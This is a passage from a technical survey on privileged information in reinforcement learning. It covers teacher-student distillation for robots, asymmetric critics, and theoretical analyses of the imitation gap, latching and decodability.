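| Repeat Previous | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.50 (the current card) |

The clearest gain is in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole while observing positions but no velocities. Giving the critic only the pole's angular velocity worked as well as giving it the full state, while giving it only the cart's horizontal velocity raised the return to just 0.17. Most of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the last column is biased upward because it reports the best of several signals, chosen after the results were known. Ebi and colleagues say the full-state critic struggled to converge in Concentration, a card-matching game, but it ranks first in their results, with a very large standard deviation of 0.40.

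Some signals lowered the return. In Repeat First, the agent must keep naming the suit of the first card it saw. Giving the critic this suit lowered the mean return from 0.83 to 0.35, even though it seems an ideal hint. The gap is about twice its standard error, and with 27 signals compared, one or two gaps of this size could easily arise by chance. But the full state also lowered the return in Count Recall, from 0.85 to 0.75. Unbiasedness ensures that a well-trained critic moves the policy in the right direction on average, but it doesn't determine how quickly a critic with additional inputs becomes well trained.

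## Teacher-student distillation in robotics

In robotics, the teacher chooses actions using the simulator's state, part of which is hidden from the real robot. The student acts on the sensor readings that the robot will have. An asymmetric actor-critic, by contrast, uses the hidden state only to score actions.

### The training pipeline

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Train the teacher. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often PPO, trains a policy $\pi_T$ that reads the simulator's state $s$. Most of the trial and error happens here.
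2. Train the student by DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. The student $\pi_S$ controls the simulated robot from its history $h$ alone, and the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action it would have taken.
3. Copy the student to the real robot and discard the teacher.

For continuous actions such as joint positions, the student usually minimises the average squared difference from these labels:

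$$\mathbb{E}_{(h,s)\sim\pi_S}\big[\,\|\pi_S(h)-\pi_T(s)\|^2\,\big]$$

The distillation loss contains no reward, so it does not correct the student when the teacher's actions depend on information the student cannot infer. The resulting drop in performance is called the imitation gap.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning on camera images must learn both which image features matter and which movements earn reward, and a failed grasp gives no indication of which it got wrong. In teacher-student distillation, the teacher first learns to act from a short list of exact state values. The student then learns to interpret camera images, using the teacher's action as the target for each one.

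Dividing training between a teacher and a student also saves computation. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) reports that simulation with camera images typically runs at least ten times slower than physics alone. The teacher needs no images, and the student needs fewer steps because a target action carries more information than an occasional reward. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), which trained a walking robot without cameras, used 1.2 billion simulated steps for reinforcement learning and 80 million for imitation. If a camera-guided robot needed the same numbers of steps, and each step with images took ten times as much computation, the two phases would together take as much computation as 2 billion image-free steps, compared with 12 billion for reinforcement learning on images throughout.

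This advantage is not guaranteed. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) froze a pretrained vision network so that reinforcement learning did not have to learn visual features. With the same 150 GPU-hour budget, their directly trained policies outperformed distilled ones.

### Copying a driver that sees the map

Three designs from 2019 to 2022 established the main variants of the method. Their scores are outdated, but robots in 2026 still use the same ideas.

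*Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) trained a teacher and a student to drive a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The teacher received a bird's-eye map of the surrounding 64 by 64 metres, showing the road, lane boundaries, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The student received the image from one forward-facing camera. Both also received the car's speed and a command to follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight. Each predicted a series of points for the car to drive through, and a conventional controller converted these into steering, throttle and braking.

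Unlike most later teachers, this teacher was trained by imitation, on about four hours of driving by a handcrafted autopilot that used the simulator's internal state. The recordings contained no examples of recovering from mistakes, so Chen and colleagues shifted the map by up to a metre and rotated it by up to five degrees, moving the target points to match. This trained the teacher to return to its lane from positions the autopilot had never reached.

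The student learned first from the recorded drives and then from its own drives, using DAgger. The teacher could also supply target points for all four commands at every moment, so while the car was turning left, the student could learn what to do if it were told to turn right.

Chen and colleagues tested these ingredients separately, on routes with several turns in a town and weather that the student had not encountered in training:

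| How the student learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| From the autopilot's recorded drives, with no teacher | 20% |
| From the teacher, on the recorded drives | 16% |
| From the teacher, also on the student's own drives | 64% |
| From the teacher's answers to all four commands, on the recorded drives | 96% |
| Both additions | 100% |

Adding a teacher did not improve results by itself. The gain came from querying the teacher about situations and commands that the recordings did not cover, which a fixed set of demonstrations does not allow. The 20% baseline also understates what direct imitation can achieve, because its training data included no artificial disturbances. An earlier system trained with them completed 92% of routes in the same condition.

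The gap was wider on NoCrash, a benchmark that counts collisions as failures. In dense traffic in the new town, the student completed 89% of routes in familiar weather and 85% in new weather, compared with 38% and 67% for the earlier system.

A later revision of CARLA changed the graphics and the behaviour of pedestrians, which made the task harder. On empty streets in new weather, the retrained teacher still completed every route, but its student completed only 70% because of weaker perception. In dense traffic and familiar weather, the teacher completed only 46% of routes and the student a similar 51%. Better vision would not have helped the student much there, because the teacher had not learned to drive well enough.

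As an alternative, Chen and colleagues predicted the map from the camera image and let the map-reading policy drive. This completed at most 65% of routes in the same navigation task, compared with 100% for the student. The predicted maps looked good on recorded data, but small errors in unfamiliar situations caused the policy to drive incorrectly. This result is consistent with what Lopez-Paz and colleagues suspected, that predicting the privileged information can be harder than the task itself.

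### Walking by feel

Cameras do not reliably show much of the hidden state that affects a walking robot, such as whether the ground is slippery or will give way, but the robot's legs react differently on such ground. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) built a student that relied on these reactions. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, had no camera input and walked using proprioception, the sensing of its own joints and body motion.

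The teacher read the height of the terrain at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any external pushes. One part of its network compressed this information into a vector $\bar l_t$, and another part combined the vector with the robot's own measurements to choose an action $\bar a_t$. The student computed its versions, $l_t$ and $a_t$, from the last two seconds of proprioception, and minimised

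$$\mathcal L=\|\bar a_t-a_t\|^2+\|\bar l_t-l_t\|^2$$

The second term gives the student a direct reason to work out what the terrain is like, in addition to copying the resulting movement.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a student of the same kind, with a shorter memory of 0.4 seconds, by reinforcement learning alone. It never learned to balance and walk, although the same network succeeded when it had a teacher. Reducing the student's memory from two seconds to a single reading of 20 milliseconds made the robot much worse at climbing steps, mainly because its hind legs caught on them. A sustained sideways push moved the robot 35.5% less off course with the longer memory.

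To find out what the student had inferred, the researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal activity. When a front foot struck a step, the reconstruction showed higher ground ahead, and the robot lifted that foot higher on the next stride, a reflex nobody had programmed.

The simulator contained only rigid hills, steps and stairs, yet the robot walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water. It also walked over steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load, which it had never done in training. Two robots completed four missions of an hour each in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a search competition in underground and urban spaces, without a locomotion failure. But a blind robot has to touch an obstacle to detect it, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

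Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, added a map of terrain heights, which the robot built from depth cameras or laser scans. Such maps are often wrong. Tall grass looks like solid ground, and reflective floors look like trenches. The teacher received exact heights, while the student received heights with simulated errors. In 60% of episodes the noise was ordinary, in 30% the map was badly offset, and in 10% it was useless.

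The student combined both senses in a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network produced a vector $b_t$ that Miki and colleagues call a belief state, although it does not consist of probabilities:

$$b_t=g_b(b'_t)+\alpha_t\odot l^e_t$$

Here $l^e_t$ encodes the current height readings, and $b'_t$ combines them with proprioception and memory. The function $g_b$ is a small neural network. The gate $\alpha_t$ multiplies each part of $l^e_t$ by a number between 0 and 1, so values near 0 suppress that part. Training minimised the error in copying the teacher's action plus the error in reconstructing the true terrain and other hidden quantities from $b_t$.

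On flat ground, the new controller walked at 1.2 metres per second, twice as fast as the blind one. It reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the blind controller began to fail at 20 cm. In one test, the robot prepared to step onto a foam block that its sensors registered as solid. Its estimate of the terrain height fell as soon as its foot sank in, and stayed low after the foot left the block. The robot also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling. The hike took 78 minutes, two more than a hiking guide suggests for people, though the researchers had to reattach a shoe and change batteries.

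In these tasks the robot gets much of the missing information by walking. Friction, load and stiffness affect how the legs move, so a student with memory can infer them even though the teacher it imitates never needed to investigate. A ledge is harder to detect because the map shows nothing behind an edge that blocks the sensor's view. Miki and colleagues warn that the student assumes the ground continues there and might step off. They suggest that a future controller could probe uncertain ground with a foot. A teacher that already receives the exact terrain has no reason to demonstrate such probing, just as the fully informed agent at the two doors never looks.

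### Estimating the teacher's summary

In Rapid Motor Adaptation, Kumar and colleagues kept the teacher's action network and replaced only its source of privileged information. They trained a smaller and cheaper four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, in two phases.

In the first, the simulator supplied 17 numbers $e_t$ describing the robot's load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the local terrain height. An encoder $\mu$ compressed them into a summary $z_t$ of eight numbers. A base policy $\pi$ used the summary together with the robot's measured state $x_t$ and previous action:

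$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,a_{t-1},z_t)$$

PPO trained the encoder and policy together, so the summary came to contain whatever helped the robot walk.

In the second phase, an adaptation module $\phi$ learned to estimate the summary from the last 50 states and actions, covering half a second, by minimising $\|\hat z_t-z_t\|^2$. The simulated robot walked using the module's own estimates from the start, when they were random. The training data therefore included stumbles, and the module learned to give useful estimates after a mistake. On the real robot, the base policy acted 100 times per second and the module updated its estimate 10 times per second.

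Kumar and colleagues tested the methods in simulation with loads, friction and motor strengths that went somewhat beyond the training range and changed during the walk:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base policy with the true summary | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| One policy for all conditions, with no summary | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 original numbers | 56.5% |
| Base policy with adaptation switched off | 52.1% |

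Using an estimated summary instead of the true one lowered performance by only 2.7 percentage points. The policy with no summary had also trained under varied conditions, but it learned to walk conservatively because it had no estimate of the current ones. Estimating all 17 numbers worked even worse. Different combinations of them can have the same effect on the robot's movement, so it is impossible to tell those combinations apart using the robot's history, and the policy does not need to.

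On the real robot, the method succeeded in 90% of runs over an oily sheet, 80% over pebbles and 70% down the stairs of a hiking trail, although its training had included no stairs. The robot could carry up to 12 kg, which is as much as it weighs. The indoor comparisons used only five trials per method, so their percentages are rough estimates.

The approach remains in use with richer sensors. *Reflex* (2026) trains a humanoid's visual module to predict the privileged summary from a history of colour and depth images, and keeps the action network fixed. *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) also keeps a state-based policy, for a robot arm, but estimates the policy's original inputs from images. Its training combines the error in the estimated state with the error in the resulting action, which gives more weight to mistakes that affect control. The real arm succeeded in 19 of 25 recorded episodes,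 or 19 of 27 if two safety stops count as failures.

### From simulator state to cameras

Xue and colleagues used distillation to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk between two tables, put down an object, pick up another and turn around. The teacher received the exact positions of the objects and tables, the forces at the fingertips and the current stage of the task. It issued commands to an existing controller that handled balance and walking. Even with this information, the teacher at first succeeded less than 10% of the time. Success rose to nearly 95% when the researchers started its reinforcement learning episodes from moments in 200 simulated demonstrations controlled by humans.

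The student received colour images and proprioception. It learned from both the teacher's episodes, which showed the task done well, and its own, which contained the mistakes it needed to correct. The teacher trained on 16 GPUs and the student on 64, so rendering still required considerable compute.

On the real robot, the student completed 54 of 59 consecutive cycles (92%) with no real-world training. An expert with more than 1,000 hours of experience controlling the same robot remotely succeeded every time but took slightly longer per cycle (21.4 seconds versus 20.2). A person with about an hour of practice succeeded in 73% of attempts. These comparisons show that the finished system works well, but not how much the privileged teacher contributed.

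*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares camera policies distilled from state-based teachers in simulation with policies cloned from 100 real demonstrations. On three tasks with a real robot arm, the distilled policies succeeded 85%, 56% and 15% of the time, while the cloned policies succeeded about 2% of the time on each. However, the distilled policies learned from 80,000 simulated episodes, so the difference reflects the amount of data as well as the teacher.

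A more direct test of privileged information comes from Grigorov, Darvish and Vijaykumar (2026), in *FOCUS*, who merged the teacher and student into one policy. The policy can act either on an encoding of the simulator's state or on an encoding of a colour and depth image. The critic always uses the state when it scores actions. For each batch of experience, a random draw decides which encoding the policy uses, and the probability of choosing the image moves gradually toward

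$$\lambda=\min\left\{w\lambda_{\max},\ \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{mean}}}{k_{\text{mean}}},\ \frac{\varepsilon_{q}}{k_{q}}\right\}$$

Here $k_{\text{mean}}$ is the average KL divergence between the action probabilities that the policy produces from the image and from the state, and $k_q$ is the 90th percentile of that divergence. The two $\varepsilon$ values are tolerances, and each ratio is capped at 1. For example, if the average divergence is twice its tolerance, the image controls at most half of the batches. The percentile keeps this share low while the two inputs still lead to very different actions in a minority of situations. The first term, $w\lambda_{\max}$, combines a warm-up schedule with an overall limit. A separate loss trains the image encoder so that the policy produces the same action probabilities from the image as from the state, which amounts to distillation inside a single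 network.

Grigorov and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives on five simulated robot-arm tasks. The three-stage baseline trains a teacher, distils a student and then improves the student by reinforcement learning. All of the policies in this table used only camera images and the robot's own measurements at test time:

| Training method | Reach | Lift | Push | Open drawer | Pick and place | Mean |
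|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privileged information | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Asymmetric actor-critic | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Three-stage teacher-student | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| FOCUS | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The two standard uses of privileged information did worse on average than using none, but this ranking is uncertain because each method had only two training runs. In pick and place, the spread of the asymmetric actor-critic's results implies that one run reached about 0.93 and the other about 0. FOCUS was more consistent and learned faster. Its success rate in pick and place, averaged over all of training, was 0.61, compared with 0.12 for the best alternative.

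A simpler version, with only the switch and the loss that aligns the two sets of action probabilities, did as well or better on two of the three hardest tasks. Replacing the adaptive switch with a fixed schedule also gave high final success but slowed learning. The alignment loss looks more important than the adaptive switch for the final result, since removing it reduced success in pushing from 0.85 to 0.10. Grigorov and colleagues have not tested the method on a physical robot.

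On real robot arms, some recent policies that learned directly from images have outperformed distilled students. Marangola and colleagues found that direct training succeeded in 66.7% of peg insertions and 76.7% of attempts to push a T-shaped block into place, compared with 23.3% and 30.0% for distillation. Direct training still used privileged information, because the critic received the simulator's state, so these results are evidence only against using a privileged teacher. *Squint* (2026) also found that direct training beat distillation from a state-based expert. After 15 minutes of training, the direct approach succeeded in 91.3% of 80 real trials.

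### What the simulator leaves out

Privileged information is exact only about the simulator. A teacher can respond to a hidden variable only if the simulator includes it, and a student can learn to infer it only if it affected the training episodes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) lists many physical effects that simulators usually omit or simplify. For example, batteries lose voltage under load, which weakens the motors. Joints wear and heat up, and supposedly rigid parts bend.

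Varying one property in simulation can sometimes prepare a robot for a related one that was not simulated. Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength in training, so a robot with a fading battery would presumably resemble one with weak motors, within the range they simulated. Lee and colleagues' success in mud and snow shows that a student can cope with some physics that the simulator lacks. Neither result guarantees a sensible response to a fault unlike anything in training.

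Simulators model other hidden variables inaccurately. Real materials deform on contact and alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulators often reduce contact to a few points with simple friction rules. The teacher therefore receives precise contact forces computed from an inaccurate model. Reinforcement learning can exploit inaccuracies in a simulator. When Miki and colleagues built simulated stairs from a height map, the risers were slightly sloped, and the policy learned to use the slopes. It transferred poorly to real stairs until the researchers rebuilt the simulated ones from boxes.

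Copying the teacher more closely does not correct errors of this kind. In the hardest of the three tasks in *Emergent Dexterity*, the teacher succeeded 90% of the time in simulation and the student 84%, but the student succeeded 15% of the time on the real arm. Most of the loss therefore occurred in the transfer from simulation to the real arm.

Measuring the real robot helps make the simulation match it. Xue and colleagues found that the humanoid's hands, which use high gear ratios, moved differently from the simulated ones. They replayed the same grasping motion on both and adjusted the simulated stiffness and damping until the movements matched. They also had to align the simulated camera with the real one, because the real camera's mounting differs between robots of the same model and can drift over time.

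According to Lee's robotics notes, many simulators pause while the policy computes its next action, whereas a real robot keeps moving. A policy that acts 10 to 50 times per second has 20 to 100 milliseconds between updates, so a late action can respond to a situation that has already changed. The notes recommend measuring these delays, reproducing them in simulation, and randomising whatever remains uncertain within plausible limits. Very wide randomisation tends to produce cautious, imprecise movement.

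People are harder to measure and model than motors. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans typically follow predefined motions with basic reactions to the robot, and that a policy could exploit this. A teacher given the exact position of every simulated person may learn to pass close by them because they always move as expected, and its student would copy that behaviour around real people.

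## When a student cannot copy a better-informed teacher

A student can minimise its imitation loss perfectly on unlimited data and still act far worse than its teacher. When the teacher's choice depends on information that cannot be inferred from the student's history, the student's best fit is an average over what the teacher might do.

### The averaged policy

Suppose the student chooses among a few separate actions and minimises cross-entropy, which differs from the forward KL divergence only by a constant. After history $h$, the hidden state is $s$ with probability $b(s)$, and the teacher then takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_T(a\mid s)$. The student's expected loss is

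$$-\sum_s b(s)\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\,\log\pi_S(a\mid h)\;=\;-\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid h)\,\log\pi_S(a\mid h)$$

where

$$\bar\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_s b(s)\,\pi_T(a\mid s)$$

The right-hand side of the first equation is the cross-entropy between $\bar\pi$ and the student's policy, and it is smallest when the two are equal. The best student therefore takes each action with the teacher's probability of taking it, averaged over the belief. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls this policy averaging. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same average for language models. A student that minimises squared error, as many students in robotics do, learns the teacher's mean action instead. If the teacher passes an obstacle on the left in one state and on the right in another, the mean action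 can steer the student into the obstacle.

In the two-door problem, the teacher never looks first, and it opens the left door in half of the episodes and the right door in the other half. The averaged policy therefore never looks either. It opens a door at random and earns −45 on average. Its loss stays at $\ln 2$ (0.69) because no student can predict, before looking, which door the teacher will open. A student that looked in one episode out of ten, and then opened the safe door, would earn 5.4 points more on average, but its loss at the start would rise to 0.80.

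Vuorio and colleagues reach the same result for their version of the puzzle, apart from a discount factor. They also give an example without a simulator. Fruit pickers judge ripeness by touch as well as sight, so a robot that copies them with only a camera may pick fruit that is ripe on only one side. The robot would do better to turn around and inspect any fruit it is unsure about, but no demonstration shows this.

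Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's policy and the averaged one, rather than for the reward that the student loses. *Racing the Clock* (2026), on robots that search for objects, uses the same average to describe the gap. *RAIL* (2026) states that there is no gap if, given the student's observation, the teacher's observation provides no further information about the teacher's action. A teacher can thus have a great deal of privileged information without creating a gap, as long as the information doesn't change what it does, but in practice it often does. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that more information makes the teacher better and faster to train, but also lets it rely on facts that the student cannot derive, such as the location of a goal.

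### Acting on a random draw from the belief

Following the averaged policy is equivalent to drawing one state at random from the agent's belief and doing what the teacher would do there. This is a form of posterior sampling, and it ignores the size of the penalty for a mistake. After one growl in the tiger problem, for example, an agent that always opens the opposite door loses 6.5 on average. An agent using posterior sampling opens that door only 85% of the time, in line with its belief, so it meets the tiger in 25.5% of episodes and loses about 18 on average.

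Cai and colleagues prove that no choice of training data or divergence removes the problem. Their counterexamples have one step, two states, two observations and two actions. They also satisfy the condition from the belief-weighted critic, that the distance between two observation distributions is at least $\kappa$ times the distance between the beliefs that produce them. The distilled policy can still fall short of the best deployable one by almost $(1-\kappa)/4$ of the maximum reward, which is about an eighth at $\kappa=0.5$.

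Posterior sampling is much less harmful when the agent can undo its mistakes. Suppose the penalty for opening the wrong door were 1 point instead of 100, and the agent could then open the other door. The averaged policy would earn 10 or 9 points with equal probability, for an average of 9.5. Looking first would earn 9, so the teacher's failure to look would do no harm. A walking robot that underestimates how slippery the ground is may stumble, but the stumble improves its next estimate, whereas a robot that wrongly guesses that the ground continues beyond a ledge may not get a second attempt.

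### The lighthouse and the poisoned doors

Even when every mistake is reversible, the student can waste a lot of time, because it draws a new state from its belief at every step. Weihs and colleagues show this with an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor with positions from $-N$ to $N$. The goal is equally likely to be at either end, and the agent sees only $i$ positions in each direction. The best deployable policy picks a direction, walks until the end comes into view, and turns back if the goal is not there. The teacher sees the whole corridor and walks straight to the goal.

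Until the agent sees an end, both goal positions are equally likely, and the averaged policy steps left or right at random. With $N=10$ and a view of one position, the best deployable policy takes 19 steps on average, while the averaged policy takes 91, including 81 to get within sight of an end.

In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher could see. They trained 25 students by behaviour cloning for each combination of teacher and student sight ranges, and tested every student on 200 episodes. Students were close to optimal when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. They were much slower when the teacher saw only slightly farther, though the largest differences in sight did not always produce the worst students.

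Later reinforcement learning can sometimes repair an averaged policy, but imitation may leave the student unlikely to try the actions it needs to learn. In the Poisoned Doors task, the first door gives a reward of 1 to an agent that enters a fixed code. The code is the same in every episode, so an agent could learn it by trial and error. One of the other doors, chosen at random each episode, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it at once. With four doors, the averaged policy picks at random among the three without a code and loses 0.67 on average. It never tries the code, so reinforcement learning would have to undo what the student has learned and then find the code by chance.

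In the experiments, imitation scored −0.59, and the standard combinations of imitation with reinforcement learning scored −0.17. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, presumably because it avoided the poisoned doors without finding the code. The only method that scored 1 stops imitating where the student cannot predict the teacher. It is one of the remedies in the next section.

### Latching

The averaged policy depends on which policy produced the training histories. Under DAgger, the student chose the past actions without seeing the hidden state, so only the observations that followed are evidence about that state. Under behaviour cloning, the teacher chose the actions, so they are also evidence of what the teacher could see. A cloned student learns to use this evidence. After deployment the past actions are its own guesses, but it still treats them as if a better-informed teacher had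 chosen them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, analyse a simple case with five levers, or arms. In each episode one arm, $c$, is correct. The teacher knows which and usually pulls it. The student remembers every pull and the feedback $o$ after each, which is sometimes wrong. Its belief about the correct arm, under the two ways of training, is

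$$p_{\text{cloned}}(c\mid h)\;\propto\; p(c)\prod_i \pi_T(a_i\mid c)\,\Pr(o_i\mid a_i,c)$$

$$p_{\text{DAgger}}(c\mid h)\;\propto\; p(c)\prod_i \Pr(o_i\mid a_i,c)$$

The only difference is the factor $\pi_T(a_i\mid c)$, the probability that the teacher would have pulled that arm. Suppose the teacher is right 90% of the time and the feedback is right 70% of the time. The student pulls an arm at random and gets negative feedback. Its belief that the arm is correct should fall from 20% to 10%, but the cloned student's belief rises to 79%. If it pulls the same arm and gets negative feedback again, its belief rises to 98%, when it should be 4%.

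Swamy and colleagues call this repetition of past actions latching. In the settings where cloning failed, the student kept pulling its first, random choice and was right in only a fifth of episodes, even after 2,000 pulls. They computed both students directly from the formulas, so too little data or a poorly trained network could not have caused the failure. The DAgger student matched the teacher whenever the feedback carried any information. A small change in either error rate could determine whether cloning worked. Cloning could work with noisier feedback when the teacher made more mistakes. This fits the formula, because a less reliable teacher's actions are weaker evidence.

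The effect is familiar from cars that learn from human drivers. Swamy and colleagues cite reports of policies that repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration command. They reproduced the problem with two simulated running robots, whose teacher knew the target speed for the episode. One student was told only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and the other learned the target after 200 steps. Giving cloned students the last five steps of history made them perform worse. DAgger students did not decline as sharply, and with enough time, DAgger students with the history predicted the teacher's actions better than those without it. Each method was run only four times.

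The student needs memory to infer what the teacher knows, but under behaviour cloning memory also lets it latch onto its own past actions. Swamy and colleagues show that practice in the environment avoids this if the history eventually reveals the hidden information and the agent can recover from early mistakes. In the long run, the average reward a DAgger student loses per step is then at most its eventual error times the reward lost in recovering from one wrong action. The bound for cloning adds up all the errors in the episode, and in some problems the loss is that large.

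This guarantee applies to an average over an ever longer episode, so the effect of a limited number of early mistakes shrinks to zero. It does not protect an agent whose first wrong action ends the episode, as at the two doors.

### When the history determines the state

The averaged policy is identical to the teacher's if the student always knows the hidden state. Cai and colleagues describe one condition under which this happens, the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must determine the first state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state. The student can then work out the state at every step.

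The condition covers several kinds of problem:

- The starting state is fixed and actions have fully predictable effects. The agent can work out the state from its own actions, even if its observations are useless.
- Each observation can come from only one state. Theorists call this a Block MDP, because the observations divide into separate blocks, one for each state.
- The last $k$ observations and actions determine the state, including cases where nobody knows $k$ in advance.

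Cai and colleagues then train the teacher with ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulator's states. They use examples from the teacher's episodes to train a decoder that identifies the current state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. After deployment, the student runs the decoder at every step, using the decoder's last estimate as the previous state, and takes the action the teacher would take in the decoded state. If the decoder makes a mistake in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the teacher's episodes, the student's return is at most $H\epsilon$ below the teacher's, where $H$ is the episode length and rewards are at most 1 per step.

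The number of episodes and the computing time are both polynomial in the size of the problem. This improves on the guarantee for the belief-weighted critic, whose computing time was quasi-polynomial. Song and colleagues note that without privileged information, a problem whose last $L$ observations determine the state can require a number of episodes proportional to $A^L$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With four actions and $L=10$, $A^L$ is about a million.

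The two-door puzzle is not perfectly decodable at the first step, and neither are many robot tasks in which the history reveals most of the state but not all of it. Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the full state of three simulated walkers from the last one to five camera images. The predictions were fairly good later in an episode but worse at the start. On the humanoid, the largest errors were in how fast the limbs were rotating, which is hard to see in an image but matters for balance. Some of the error may come from imperfect networks, so the results are evidence against perfect decodability but do not disprove it.

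### Approximate decodability

For such cases, Song and colleagues bound the loss in terms of the shortfall in decodability, which is one minus the probability of the most likely state. If the total reward in an episode is between 0 and 1, then

$$J(\pi_T)-J(\bar\pi)\;\le\;2\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\bar\pi}\Big[1-\max_s b_t(s)\Big]$$

The factor of 2 comes from posterior sampling. The student draws a state from the belief and does what the teacher would do in that state. The drawn state can differ from the true state only if at least one of them is not the most likely state. Each has a probability equal to the shortfall of not being the most likely state, so the probability that they differ is at most twice the shortfall. In the two-door example, the shortfall of 0.5 at the start already makes the bound 1, so it guarantees nothing.

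To find out when the shortfall stays small, Song and colleagues study what they call a perturbed Block MDP. At each step, the observation identifies the state with probability at least $1-\delta$. Otherwise it can be anything, including an observation that normally indicates a different state, as when a sensor occasionally gives a wrong reading.

If the environment's dynamics are deterministic, an agent can soon recognise a wrong reading, because each good observation narrows its belief and predictable transitions do not spread it out again. The shortfall is at most $\delta$ at the start and then shrinks exponentially, so the total over the episode is at most a constant times $\delta$, regardless of its length.

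When the dynamics are random, memory may not help the student at all. In the extreme case, the environment picks a new state at random at every step, so earlier observations carry no information about the current state. However much the student remembers, its current observation can still mislead it with probability $\delta$ at each step. With $\delta=0.01$ and 100 steps, 63% of episodes contain at least one wrong observation. If the teacher takes a different action in every state, no student can closely reproduce the teacher's episodes.

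Reinforcement learning does not have to reproduce them. In the same extreme case, it only has to find the best action for each observation, which is easy. More generally, it needs a good approximation to the belief, even if that belief is uncertain. Song and colleagues prove that the belief computed from the last $L$ observations and actions differs from the full belief by at most

$$2\sqrt S\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

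on average, for $S$ states, where the difference is the sum of absolute differences in probability. With 100 states and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 0.13 for a window of four steps and 0.0008 for eight. It holds for random dynamics as well as deterministic ones. Longer memory therefore lets reinforcement learning come closer to the best deployable policy, but it cannot help a student that has to know the state when the full history leaves the state uncertain.

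| Method | Deterministic dynamics | Random dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation with window $L$ | Loses at most a constant times $\delta$, plus $2H\sqrt S\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$ | In some problems, no window lets the student match the teacher's episodes |
| Reinforcement learning with window $L$ | Loses at most $(8\delta)^{L/3}$ times a polynomial in the problem's size | Same bound |

The bound for reinforcement learning applies to a specialised algorithm whose computing time grows exponentially with $L$, not to the methods that train robots. The negative result for distillation limits how closely the student can copy the teacher, but it does not show that the student earns much less reward than the best deployable policy. That policy receives the same wrong readings, and a few wrong actions may reduce reward only slightly. Experiments are needed to measure how much reward is lost through distillation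 in realistic tasks.

### Walking with and without motor noise

Song and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated tasks in which a two-legged walker had to run and a dog and a humanoid had to walk. The teacher received the simulator's state, while the students received the last three camera images. The competing method was reinforcement learning on the same images, with no privileged information. They repeated each experiment five times and trained every method until it stopped improving.

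Without added noise, when the simulator's dynamics are deterministic, DAgger had the best final performance on all three bodies and reached it sooner than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the teacher. Behaviour cloning kept up on the walker but fell behind on the dog and the humanoid. Its disadvantage also grew strongly as episodes lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, while DAgger's grew less. Earlier research had found little such growth on similar tasks where the student could in principle match the expert exactly. Song and colleagues therefore suspect the cause is the teacher's extra information rather than a shortage of data.

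They then added random noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and gave the policies two, three or four images. Reinforcement learning improved relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and outperformed it at the higher levels. Using more images sometimes improved reinforcement learning but slowed its training, and did not improve DAgger. The theory predicts this pattern for random dynamics.

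Another prediction was that reinforcement learning would do worst on the body where a short window of images loses the most information. The researchers estimated this loss by comparing beliefs based on two to five images with a belief based on ten. The estimated loss was largest on the dog, where reinforcement learning came closest to optimal, and adding motor noise to the humanoid barely changed it. The estimates are rough because they relied on simplified beliefs and on the teacher's episodes, but they do not support the idea that this loss explains differences between tasks.

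None of these tasks rewards an agent for taking extra steps to gather information. Song and colleagues restrict their study to problems in which the observations reveal most of the state, and leave tasks like the two-door example to future work.

### Copying a teacher trained with extra noise

A student's uncertainty about the state matters only if it leads to uncertainty about the teacher's action. If two states look identical to the student but the teacher acts the same way in both, the student can copy the teacher perfectly. Song and colleagues show that their bound still holds if we replace the probability of the most likely state with that of the teacher's most likely action, $\max_a\bar\pi(a\mid h)$. A teacher that acts similarly in similar states is therefore easier to copy, even if the student's observations are no better.

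One way to get such a teacher is to add noise to its actions during its own training. For example, a robot may have to step onto a plank. With perfect motors, any point on the plank works equally well, so the teacher may choose the left edge in one state and the right edge in a nearly identical one. When its motors are noisy, the teacher learns to aim for the middle in both states, which a student can copy even if it cannot tell them apart.

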